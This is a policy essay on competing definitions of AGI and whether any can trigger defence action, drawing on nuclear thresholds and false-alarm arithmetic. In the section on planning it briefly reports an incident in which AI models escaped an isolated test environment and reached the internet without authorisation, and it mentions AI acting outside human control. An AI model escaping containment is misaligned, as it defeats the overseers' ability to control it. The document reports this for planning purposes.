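# Competing definitions of AGI and whether any can trigger defence or intelligence action

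## What AGI means and what a policy trigger is

People agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They disagree about which tasks count, which people to compare the AI with and how to measure whether it matches them. This disagreement becomes a practical problem when someone wants to base a decision on whether an AI system is AGI.

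Suppose a defence ministry writes into a plan: "When a rival achieves AGI, place our leading AI laboratories under military guard." Some years later, a foreign company announces a new model amid widespread press coverage of AGI, and an official must decide whether the condition has been met. The official could look at test scores, employment figures, what the company's president told an interviewer, or an intelligence estimate, but these might well support different answers. The plan gives the official no way to tell when to act, and anyone revising it needs to know what people have meant by AGI, which has varied from the start.

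### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races that he prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns self-replicating factories and the weapons they might produce. AI appears late, as a second route to the same danger. Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They would reason with general knowledge, and their owners could use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle.

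Gubrud cared whether machines could replace people, not whether they were conscious or designed like a brain. He thought that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because people tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. A state that could do without them would own a war machine it could order into action "without delay or resistance".

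The earliest known definition was therefore partly military, which later readers can easily miss. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, quoted Gubrud's sentence without the words "industrial or military". Gubrud also expected real systems to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". This is awkward for anyone drafting an order that depends on the arrival of human-level AI, because on his view a machine might be far below people at some things and far above them at others without ever being at the human level.

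A few years after Gubrud's paper, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and needed a title. Goertzel recalled in a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too edgy. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, and the phrase did not spread from it. The participants' dates differ slightly. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, put the suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007, while Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* gives "2002 or so" and 2005.

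The book moved the emphasis from replacing people to learning. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI would have some self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied settings, and learn to solve problems it didn't know about when its makers built it. Goertzel kept the term because he liked the alternatives less, though he wrote that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

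For years the term AGI was used mainly by a small community of researchers who wanted AI research to be more ambitious. Then companies took it up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all declared that they mean to build AGI, according to *AGI*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies have not always had a definition to go with that aim. Hanna and Bender (2025) point out in *The Myth of AGI* that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They argue that definitions vary mainly to suit the finances of whoever offers them. That is hard to prove of any single definition, but a ministry should at least note that the companies best placed to say when AGI has arrived also have a financial interest in the answer.

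### Four families of definition

Economic definitions use paid work as the measure. The best-known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Other researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues grade AI systems on five levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", mostly by comparing them with adults who have the relevant skill. They rate the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level.

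Definitions by breadth start with a list of mental abilities drawn from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Parity tests check whether a machine can do a task as well as a person. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges text with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Researchers have proposed many others, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review from the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, concludes that no empirical test is generally accepted.

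Whether AGI already exists can depend on which family of definitions is used. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models already qualified, since they could handle a wide and open-ended range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, applies a breadth definition to GPT-5, a later and stronger model, and concludes that it does not qualify because it does not match an educated adult across the whole list of abilities. If the imaginary ministry had used the word "AGI" in its plan without defining it, one careful reader could say that the order took effect in 2023 and another that it had still not taken effect by 2025.

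### Generality and performance

Part of this disagreement comes from conflating two properties. Generality is the number and variety of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) uses two examples to show that these vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, whereas the first large language models could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, but did most of them badly. Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed, cares mostly about generality and so dates AGI to the moment "when we started to have language". Morris and colleagues require both properties, and in their view a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough for its generality to count.

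A usable definition has to fix both properties by specifying the set of tasks, the people used for comparison, the level the system must reach, and the share of tasks on which it must reach that level. The required share can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system outperforms 99% of skilled adults on 60 of 100 tasks, but only 20% of them on the other 40. It is AGI if the rule is "better than half of skilled adults on most tasks", but not if the rule is "better than half on every task". It would also qualify under a rule based on the average, since 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 20 is about 67, which is above 50.

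Morris and colleagues separate performance from generality, but they grade performance finely and sort generality into only two categories, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose levels for generality too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, there are five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how much those tasks differ.

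The invented system far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. Researchers often call this uneven profile "jagged", and real systems have it too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories, which people do every day without trying.

Most evidence about such profiles comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 amid announcements that AGI had arrived. In results that AGI Society collected, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on another benchmark, AutomationBench. The gap suggests uneven ability, but the two percentages are not on the same scale, and we can't tell whether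 41.4% is below human level without knowing how people score on each test.

Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. A ministry that had set its threshold at 90% would have had to decide which score to use.

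"Frontier model", another common term in policy documents, means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues included ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 among frontier models; three years later, the term applied to GPT-6 Astra. An order that applies to "frontier models" will therefore cover much stronger systems each year without anyone amending it.

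Defence writers have sometimes merged generality and performance. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, treats AGI as another word for superintelligence, which it describes as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. A planner who used this definition would be waiting for a much more capable system than one who used the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

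On 29 September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In US government texts written since then, "super intelligence" may refer to AI of any kind. In *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, Tewari (2026) opposes the change.

### Triggers and planning assumptions

A policy trigger is a stated condition that, when met, requires a named body to take a stated action. The ministry's sentence about guarding laboratories is an incomplete trigger. It contains an action and something like a condition, but it does not specify who decides that the condition has been met or who must then act.

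A planning assumption is a possible future that an organisation prepares for without setting a condition that must be met before it acts. US joint military doctrine, as Marshall quotes it, describes an assumption as something planners suppose to be true "in the absence of facts" so that planning can continue, and which they are supposed to keep reviewing. A ministry might assume that within five years a rival will have AI able to do the work of its best network attackers, and start hardening its own networks now. Nobody has to certify anything before that work begins. If the assumption turns out to be wrong, the ministry has spent money on security that it may have wanted anyway.

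What military planners call a signpost lies between the two. The idea comes from *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending and forecasts based on past trends were no longer much use. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan, ask which could fail during the period it covers, and choose signposts to watch. A signpost is an event or threshold which shows that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. Planners then reconsider the plan, but they may decide to do nothing. A trigger leaves them less room for that, which makes it both attractive and dangerous.

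Dewar and colleagues judged that the hard part of choosing a signpost is making sure that the indication is unambiguous and that nobody has staged it to mislead. They were writing for an army that no longer knew who its main opponent would be. Both worries apply to AGI because the term is ambiguous, and companies and governments may have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what they have built.

### What a trigger might set off

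How much ambiguity a ministry can tolerate in a definition of AGI depends on the action the definition triggers. The mildest action is new intelligence collection, such as assigning more analysts to a foreign laboratory or adding a requirement to track its purchases of computer chips. If the alarm was mistaken, the ministry has wasted some effort and can reassign the staff. Procurement costs more and takes longer to undo, because contracts for computing capacity or autonomous systems can bind a budget for years.

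A trigger might also require a company or agency to secure its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Security has to come early because it is of little use once a rival has copied the weights. Emergency powers go further, and could include taking control of private data centres or restricting what researchers may publish. These powers affect a government's own citizens, who would probably go to court to ask exactly what had happened to justify them.

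The most serious action is sabotaging a rival's project, by cyberattack or physical means. If a ministry sabotages a foreign laboratory because it misread a benchmark, it has needlessly attacked another state, which may retaliate.

Dewar and colleagues' distinction between hedging and shaping actions helps sort this list. Hedging actions prepare an organisation for the failure of an assumption, while shaping actions try to prevent or cause that failure. Buying spare computing capacity in case a rival pulls ahead is a hedge. Sabotage is a shaping action, as is guarding weights to preserve a lead. Much of the hedging can start on a planning assumption alone, without anyone declaring that AGI exists. Sabotage needs a finding about a particular rival at a particular time. It is also the action that may look most dangerous to delay. Gubrud foresaw this pressure in 1997, when he wrote that rivals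 facing fully automated military production would feel pushed to pre-empt one another.

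## What a trigger must do, and whether defence planning needs one

Governments have tied security policy to technical conditions for decades, so a ministry drafting an AGI trigger has precedents to copy. Nuclear weapons are the obvious one, partly because writers on AGI make the comparison so often. Two nuclear thresholds have lasted for about half a century: a legal test of which states count as nuclear powers, and a quantity of plutonium that determines how often international inspections take place. Both are usable, although neither matches the danger exactly.

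### A test explosion before 1967

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, dated July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them. All other members promise not to make or acquire the weapons, and must let inspectors check that they aren't diverting material from peaceful uses to bombs.

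The definition is easy to apply because a nuclear explosion is hard to miss, and nobody has to judge how advanced a bomb is or how many more a state could build. A state also can't escape the definition by calling its bomb a tool for digging canals, because the definition covers any "other nuclear explosive device". The cut-off date fell 18 months before the treaty, so the governments that signed it already knew which states would qualify. The exact wording still matters. *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, a US government summary, gives the condition as "manufactured or exploded", which would include a state that had built a bomb by 1966 without ever testing it.

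The cutoff date is the arbitrary part of the treaty's definition. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and has since tested weapons. Because both tested after the cutoff, neither can ever be a nuclear-weapon state under that definition, whatever weapons it has.

The comparison with AGI is therefore weaker than it looks, because the treaty classifies states by a past event, while the ministry needs a condition that future events could meet. A test explosion would also be a poor warning, because a rival that can carry one out already has a bomb.

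### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, needed a condition that would be met before anyone had a bomb. Its model agreement with treaty members set the goal of timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but gave no figures. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group of technical experts spent several years working them out. In 1977 the group proposed values for the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

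The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for material lost during conversion and manufacture, so they differ from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

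For each amount, the IAEA also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, while plutonium still inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months. Inspectors visit more often where the material is closer to being usable. They need to know only whether 8 kg could have gone missing since their last visit, not what the government intends.

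Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium rather than the IAEA's 8 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states already keep it short of money, so any change is politically contentious. Cochran wanted to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. He cited estimates that skilled designers could get an explosion equal to 20,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb, from 3 kg of plutonium.

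A separate problem is that a rule can set a precise number for something that is hard to measure. Cochran considers a small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel, or 800 kg, is plutonium. The plant's accounts typically fail to balance by 0.5% to 1%, or 4 to 8 kg, even when nothing is stolen. This normal error is about as large as the theft that inspectors are looking for. In a plant ten times bigger, it would be 40 to 80 kg. A benchmark score in an AGI trigger will present the same problem.

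States can also cheat. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another site during inspections. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes how Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme outside the sites the agency was inspecting, though partly close to them. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections designed around declared material had not detected it. In 1997 the agency's member states adopted a model agreement with wider inspection powers.

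### The five tests

These successes and failures suggest five tests for any trigger. The table applies them to the two nuclear thresholds.

| Test | Question for the drafter | Test explosion before 1967 | 8 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Can people outside the project find out whether the condition holds? | Yes | Only where inspectors have access, and with large measurement errors |
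| Agreed | Will everyone who must act on it read it the same way? | Yes; governments knew the list when they signed | Yes as a working rule, though experts dispute the figure |
| Timely | Does it leave enough time for the action? | No; the state already has a bomb | Days to months |
| Tied to the danger | Does meeting the condition make the harm much more likely? | Loosely; it leaves out later and untested arsenals | Closely; a bomb needs the material |
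| Hard to game | Can anyone fake it, hide it or stay just below it? | Hard to fake, but a state can avoid testing | Vulnerable to false records, dummies and secret sites |

Neither threshold passes all five tests. The treaty used a condition that everyone could see and accept, at the expense of early warning. The IAEA gets earlier warning, but it needs a permanent staff of inspectors with legal access to other countries' plants, and the warning may still come too late. Cochran noted that the agency's goal was to detect missing plutonium metal within a month, although a state might need only 7 to 10 days to make bomb components from it. He thought both periods were far too short for diplomacy to work. Whether a warning is timely therefore depends on the planned action as well as the sign. A month may be long enough to move troops, but not to get a resolution through the Security Council.

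Both thresholds also depend on a physical fact, and AGI has no exact equivalent. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and radioactive. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, and some rules already set thresholds for it.

Agreement may be harder to reach than it was for nuclear weapons. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, October 2026) still called for a common way to talk about military AI across armed services, government agencies and countries. Agreed terms can also change meaning. Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'* that the US president's new name for AI, "super intelligence", was already a technical term for something else.

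### How often the alarm would be right

An informative sign can still be wrong most of the times it appears. In this invented example, a ministry believes there is a 10% chance that a rival will achieve AGI, by the ministry's chosen definition, in a given year. It watches for one sign, such as the rival's best laboratory suddenly ceasing to publish. The sign appears in 80% of the years in which the rival achieves AGI and in 20% of the years in which it doesn't.

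In 1,000 such years, the event happens in 100, and the sign appears in 80 of those. The sign also appears in 180 of the 900 years without the event. The ministry therefore gets 260 alarms, of which 80, or about 31%, are right. In probabilities, this is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). The sign raises the ministry's estimate from 10% to 31%, but more than two in three alarms are false, because years without the event are so much more common that even a modest error rate in them produces most of the alarms. Missed events are rarer than false alarms. The event happens in 20 of the 740 years without a sign, or about 3%.

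Whether 31% is good enough depends on what action the alarm triggers. Let C be the loss caused by acting on a false alarm, and L the loss the ministry avoids by acting on a true one. If p is the probability that the alarm is right, acting makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L).

A study of the rival's laboratory might lose 1 unit if the event has not happened and save a net 20 if it has. The ministry should then order the study whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%, so it can accept a sign that is wrong about 95% of the time. A military strike needs much stronger evidence. If a mistaken strike loses 900 units, because it starts a war, and a justified one saves 100, p has to be above 90%. An alarm that is right 31% of the time therefore justifies the study but not the strike. The ministry's original probability of 10% was already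 high enough to justify the study, so it had no reason to wait for a sign before ordering it.

The ministry might be able to reach 90% by requiring several signs at once. Suppose it finds more signs with the same error rates, and the signs are independent, meaning that a false appearance of one doesn't make a false appearance of another more likely.

| Signs required together | Share of true events that set off the alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
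|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 88% |
| 4 | 41% | 97% |

The alarm becomes reliable enough for the strike only when it requires four signs, and it then misses 59% of true events. Real signs would do worse because they are rarely independent. A press release, news coverage and an intelligence summary that raises concern may all come from the same boast.

The 80% and 20% are also hard to estimate. The IAEA can test its instruments on known amounts of plutonium, but nobody can test a sign of AGI on past cases, because people don't agree that there have been any. Both figures would therefore have to be somebody's judgement, and a ministry should at least write that judgement down beside the trigger so that others can challenge it.

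The 90% is also a judgement, but of a different sort. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a risk threshold as the level of risk above which someone must act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who helped found the study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and let representative institutions decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over that decision as well. On Starr's view, engineers from a laboratory could help the ministry estimate how often a sign misleads, but they shouldn't decide how sure the ministry must be before it attacks someone.

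### The case against AGI as a policy concept

Some critics think AGI is the wrong thing to watch for. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, praised the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving the term out. The article called AGI an "arbitrary term" that might matter to industry insiders but not to the main questions of national policy. It argued that the country lacked careful, evidence-based adoption of the AI it already had.

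*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the complaint more fully. It lists six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, two of which bear directly on defence planning. The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume they mean the same thing by it. "Generality debt" builds up when people rely on a tool's future flexibility to put off decisions they should make now. An order that begins "when a rival achieves AGI" may create this kind of debt, because it lets a ministry feel prepared before it has decided which danger the order is meant to address.

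*Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives a good example of false consensus. Salvaggio, who also worked on the paper about traps, traced how the definition of AGI shifted during a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. AGI started as a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. It then became "extraordinarily capable", and ended as anything that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs". Salvaggio remarked that this last version would cover calculators and automatic telephone switchboards. He also cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. His point about the definition doesn't depend on the date, but the survey part of his case is weaker now, since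 by September 2026 people were announcing that AGI had arrived.

Defence writers still have the habit that Salvaggio attacked. In a September 2026 defence journal article, *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, Gettel (2026) wrote that many experts expect "artificial intelligence" to arrive by the end of the decade, and offered to help estimate "when the AGI threshold will be crossed". He seems to use the two terms for the same thing, so a planner who wanted to act on the forecast would first have to find out what he meant.

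Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that a better definition wouldn't solve this, because "intelligence" and "generality" suggest so much that people will read hopes and fears into AGI however strictly someone defines it. They concede that careful work, such as the graded levels of Morris and colleagues, avoids some of the traps. Their argument is more persuasive for a whole field choosing its goals than for a ministry, which can put a definition in an annex and require its staff to follow it. But the ministers and journalists who will be demanding action may never read the annex.

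The critique that bears most closely on triggers is by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*. The first atomic bomb was a sensible milestone, they write, because everyone could see the explosion and its effects on the world were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither property. They sort definitions by what they measure and find a flaw in each sort:

- Definitions by effect on the world, such as outperforming people at most paid work, describe the economy as much as the machine. Nobody can confirm that one has been met until businesses have spent years putting the system to use.
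- Definitions by inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, refer to things that are hard to observe.
- Definitions by behaviour usually come down to benchmarks, and developers can train a system to beat a benchmark without making it useful for much else.

They conclude that AGI is "not actionable" and that people could identify it only in retrospect. Under the five tests, a definition based on effects is not timely, one based on inner workings is not observable, and one based on benchmarks is easy to game.

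### The case for planning anyway

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND gave the US Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee the opposite advice. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) accepted that the pace of progress was uncertain and hotly debated, but argued that the government should plan for AGI because it was plausible and its possible consequences were so serious. He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could produce, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

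Mitre's five problems were a sudden decisive weapon, a slower shift in the balance of power, non-experts able to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself. In a spoken version of the testimony, he recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, experiment with it, and plan for specific emergencies, such as losing control of a system or finding that China has pulled ahead.

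The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports similar views from a forum it held in the US Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes took part. They disagreed about what AGI meant and when it might come, but broadly agreed that the uncertainty strengthened the case for early planning, because the dangers could develop quickly once systems became more autonomous. They favoured "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking across a wide range of futures. Examples include wargames, government staff able to test AI models themselves, and secure channels through which companies can report incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-organised and funded the forum, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what experts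 in general believe.

Four months after CNAS told readers to stop obsessing over AGI, its *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledged that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but argued that policymakers should still take precautions. It added that a system able to improve itself might become superintelligent before people noticed. If so, that is a reason to prepare early and to doubt any trigger that depends on someone noticing.

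### Which objections count against planning

Most of the critics' arguments don't apply to planning. If AGI has no agreed definition, nobody can observe its arrival, and companies will exaggerate, then a ministry would be unwise to use the term as a trigger for a strike or any other action that is hard to undo. But it could still harden its networks against a million programmers based only on a planning assumption.

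Three other arguments, if right, would count against planning itself. The most important concerns speed. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI will change the economy only as fast as organisations can adopt it, which took decades for electricity and computing. That is a good reason not to plan for the job market to collapse in a single year, but it is less convincing for cyberattack, where one agency could use a new system without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they don't analyse military AI. Mitre accepts that adopting a technology has usually mattered more in military history than inventing it first. The disagreement is about whether some military uses can avoid the usual delay, and neither side offers evidence that settles it.

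Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI capabilities to spread between countries too quickly for anyone to keep a long lead. They put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025. If they are right about the spread, a plan to win a race to AGI and then dominate the world makes little sense. But rapid spread would also worsen the problem Mitre describes, in which AI makes non-experts dangerous, because more people would have the same abilities. That is a reason to start planning for that problem.

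Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument separates capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. They write that people can choose to keep AI under human oversight however capable it is. This supports planning more than it undermines it, because somebody has to arrange the oversight and check that it works. Oversight can also fail. CNAS later described an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which AI models escaped an isolated testing environment and got onto the internet without authorisation. Officials who had prepared for such an escape would have had a plan to use, whether or not anyone called the models AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and note that such AI could arrive well before or well after AGI.

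A stronger objection is that planners have limited money and attention. Hanna and Bender see talk of AGI as a way for technology executives to obtain public spending while avoiding accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' own background papers warn that a grand national project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that some measures essential if AGI is near would be useless or harmful if progress is slow. Restricting access to advanced models, for example, might prevent misuse but also hold back safety research. Uncertainty therefore justifies only some kinds of preparation. Both sides reject a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody could tell when it had succeeded, while the forum's participants consider AI research too open, too international and too dependent on private companies.

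The forum's discussion suggests that specific scenarios guide preparation better than the vague term AGI does. One speaker defined AGI as mental labour limited only by computing power, another described "deception machines" that could leave governments in a permanent fog, and another wanted a system that could "automate the process of automation". Agencies would prepare for these differently, with stronger networks for a flood of cheap programming, better ways to verify information for mass deception, and closer contact with the laboratories for automated AI research. The forum's report therefore recommends that agencies define particular capabilities and choose observable signposts for them.

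The general term "AGI" still has one advantage over a list of specific scenarios, which will miss any danger that nobody thought to include. A system that can do most mental work may produce several dangers at once, or an unfamiliar one. A wargame about AGI can explore these possibilities. Its organisers need only tell the players what the imaginary system can do, and they can run the game again if that description is wrong.

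A trigger doesn't allow that kind of correction, and Mitre's fifth problem makes the danger worse. He warned that states may act on what they think a rival's AI can do, and that misjudgements could lead to pre-emptive attacks. A ministry with a standing order to act "when a rival achieves AGI" would be exposed to this mistake. It could act on a rival company's boast to investors, or fail to act because a laboratory kept its work secret.

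## Economic definitions: outperforming people at most paid work

A ministry that wants something firmer than "AGI" in its standing order could copy the best-known definition. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Drafters may like this wording because governments already count jobs and wages, and they can use it without first settling what intelligence is.

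OpenAI attached a trigger to its definition. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. It suggested as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A trigger based on a forecast allows action before the event. But OpenAI didn't name anyone to make the forecast, and two forecasters who mean different things by "success" could give estimates of 20% and 80% even if they agree about the technology.

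### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of measuring AI by jobs predates the charter. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace Turing's imitation game. To pass, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines did acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes this as more demanding than a rival test in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

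Nilsson's test and the charter differ in ways that matter to a drafter. Nilsson asked only for acceptable work, while OpenAI asks for better work than people do. But Nilsson included physical jobs. In lecture slides about the test, he listed maids and housekeeping cleaners alongside receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers, so a program that could only operate a computer would fail part of it. He also wanted general-purpose systems that could learn one job after another. The charter's plural "systems" could cover thousands of specialised programs that together do most of the world's work, even if none of them is general.

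### Reading the charter phrase by phrase

Each of the charter's main phrases has at least two sensible readings, and the choice can decide whether a given system is AGI.

"Highly autonomous" could describe a system that finishes a task alone once somebody has written the instructions and supplied the files, or one that works out what needs doing, as an employee does. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models for the second kind of autonomy on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find context and use tools as Epoch's employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six newer models, none of which met Epoch's standard for an employee.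 A system at that level can save a colleague a lot of time, but somebody still has to find and fix its mistakes.

"Outperform" can mean producing better work or offering better value. Suppose an AI summarises a contract slightly less well than a lawyer would, but does it in two minutes for a dollar. The AI outperforms the lawyer only in the second sense, but many clients would still choose it. An intelligence agency might too, if it could have a million slightly worse AI analysts for the price of a thousand good human ones.

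The meaning of "most" depends on whether the drafter counts tasks or jobs. If every job consisted of ten equally important tasks, and an AI outperformed people at seven of them in each job, it would outperform them at 70% of tasks. But it couldn't take over any job, because every employer would still need someone for the other three tasks.

"Economically valuable work" could mean all paid work or only paid work done on computers, which is all that most current systems attempt. If, for example, computer work made up 40% of the wage bill and AI outperformed people on 80% of it, AI would lead on only 32% of all paid work (0.4 × 0.8). The same AI would therefore outperform people at most economically valuable work under the narrower definition but not the broader one.

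With the wider denominator, software alone could never qualify in this economy, because even a system that beat everyone at every computer task would lead on only 40% of paid work. To get past half, AI would also have to outperform people at more than a sixth of the physical work that makes up the other 60%. A ministry using that reading could watch a rival automate all its programming, code-breaking and intelligence analysis and still not count the result as AGI.

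AI can also change the value of work. Suppose AI makes the 32% of paid work on which it leads so cheap that spending on it falls by nine-tenths, from 32 units to 3.2, while spending on everything else stays at 68. Measured by current spending, AI now leads on 3.2 / 71.2, or about 4.5%, of paid work. This moves it further from the threshold even though it is no less capable. A drafter can prevent this by fixing the list of tasks and their weights in a base year.

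METR's tighter economic definition requires AI to take over "the vast majority of non-physical work", do it as well as an expert would, and manage complicated projects that last for months. This specifies which work counts, raises the threshold from "most" to closer to "nearly all", and sets standards for how good and how sustained the work must be. Someone would still have to decide what share counts as a vast majority.

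A ministry also can't simply refer to AGI "as OpenAI defines it", because the company's descriptions vary. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. In April 2026 the company published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A government that wants the charter's 2018 wording should copy it into its own text, where the company can't revise it.

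### Two attempts to measure it

In October 2025, two groups published benchmarks of paid work. OpenAI researchers built one of them, so it is the closest thing to an official test of the definition in the company's charter, though they didn't present it as an AGI test.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, the researchers selected the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mainly of computer work. An occupation qualified as computer work if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. *GDPval* therefore covers mainly computer work, a narrower denominator than all paid work.

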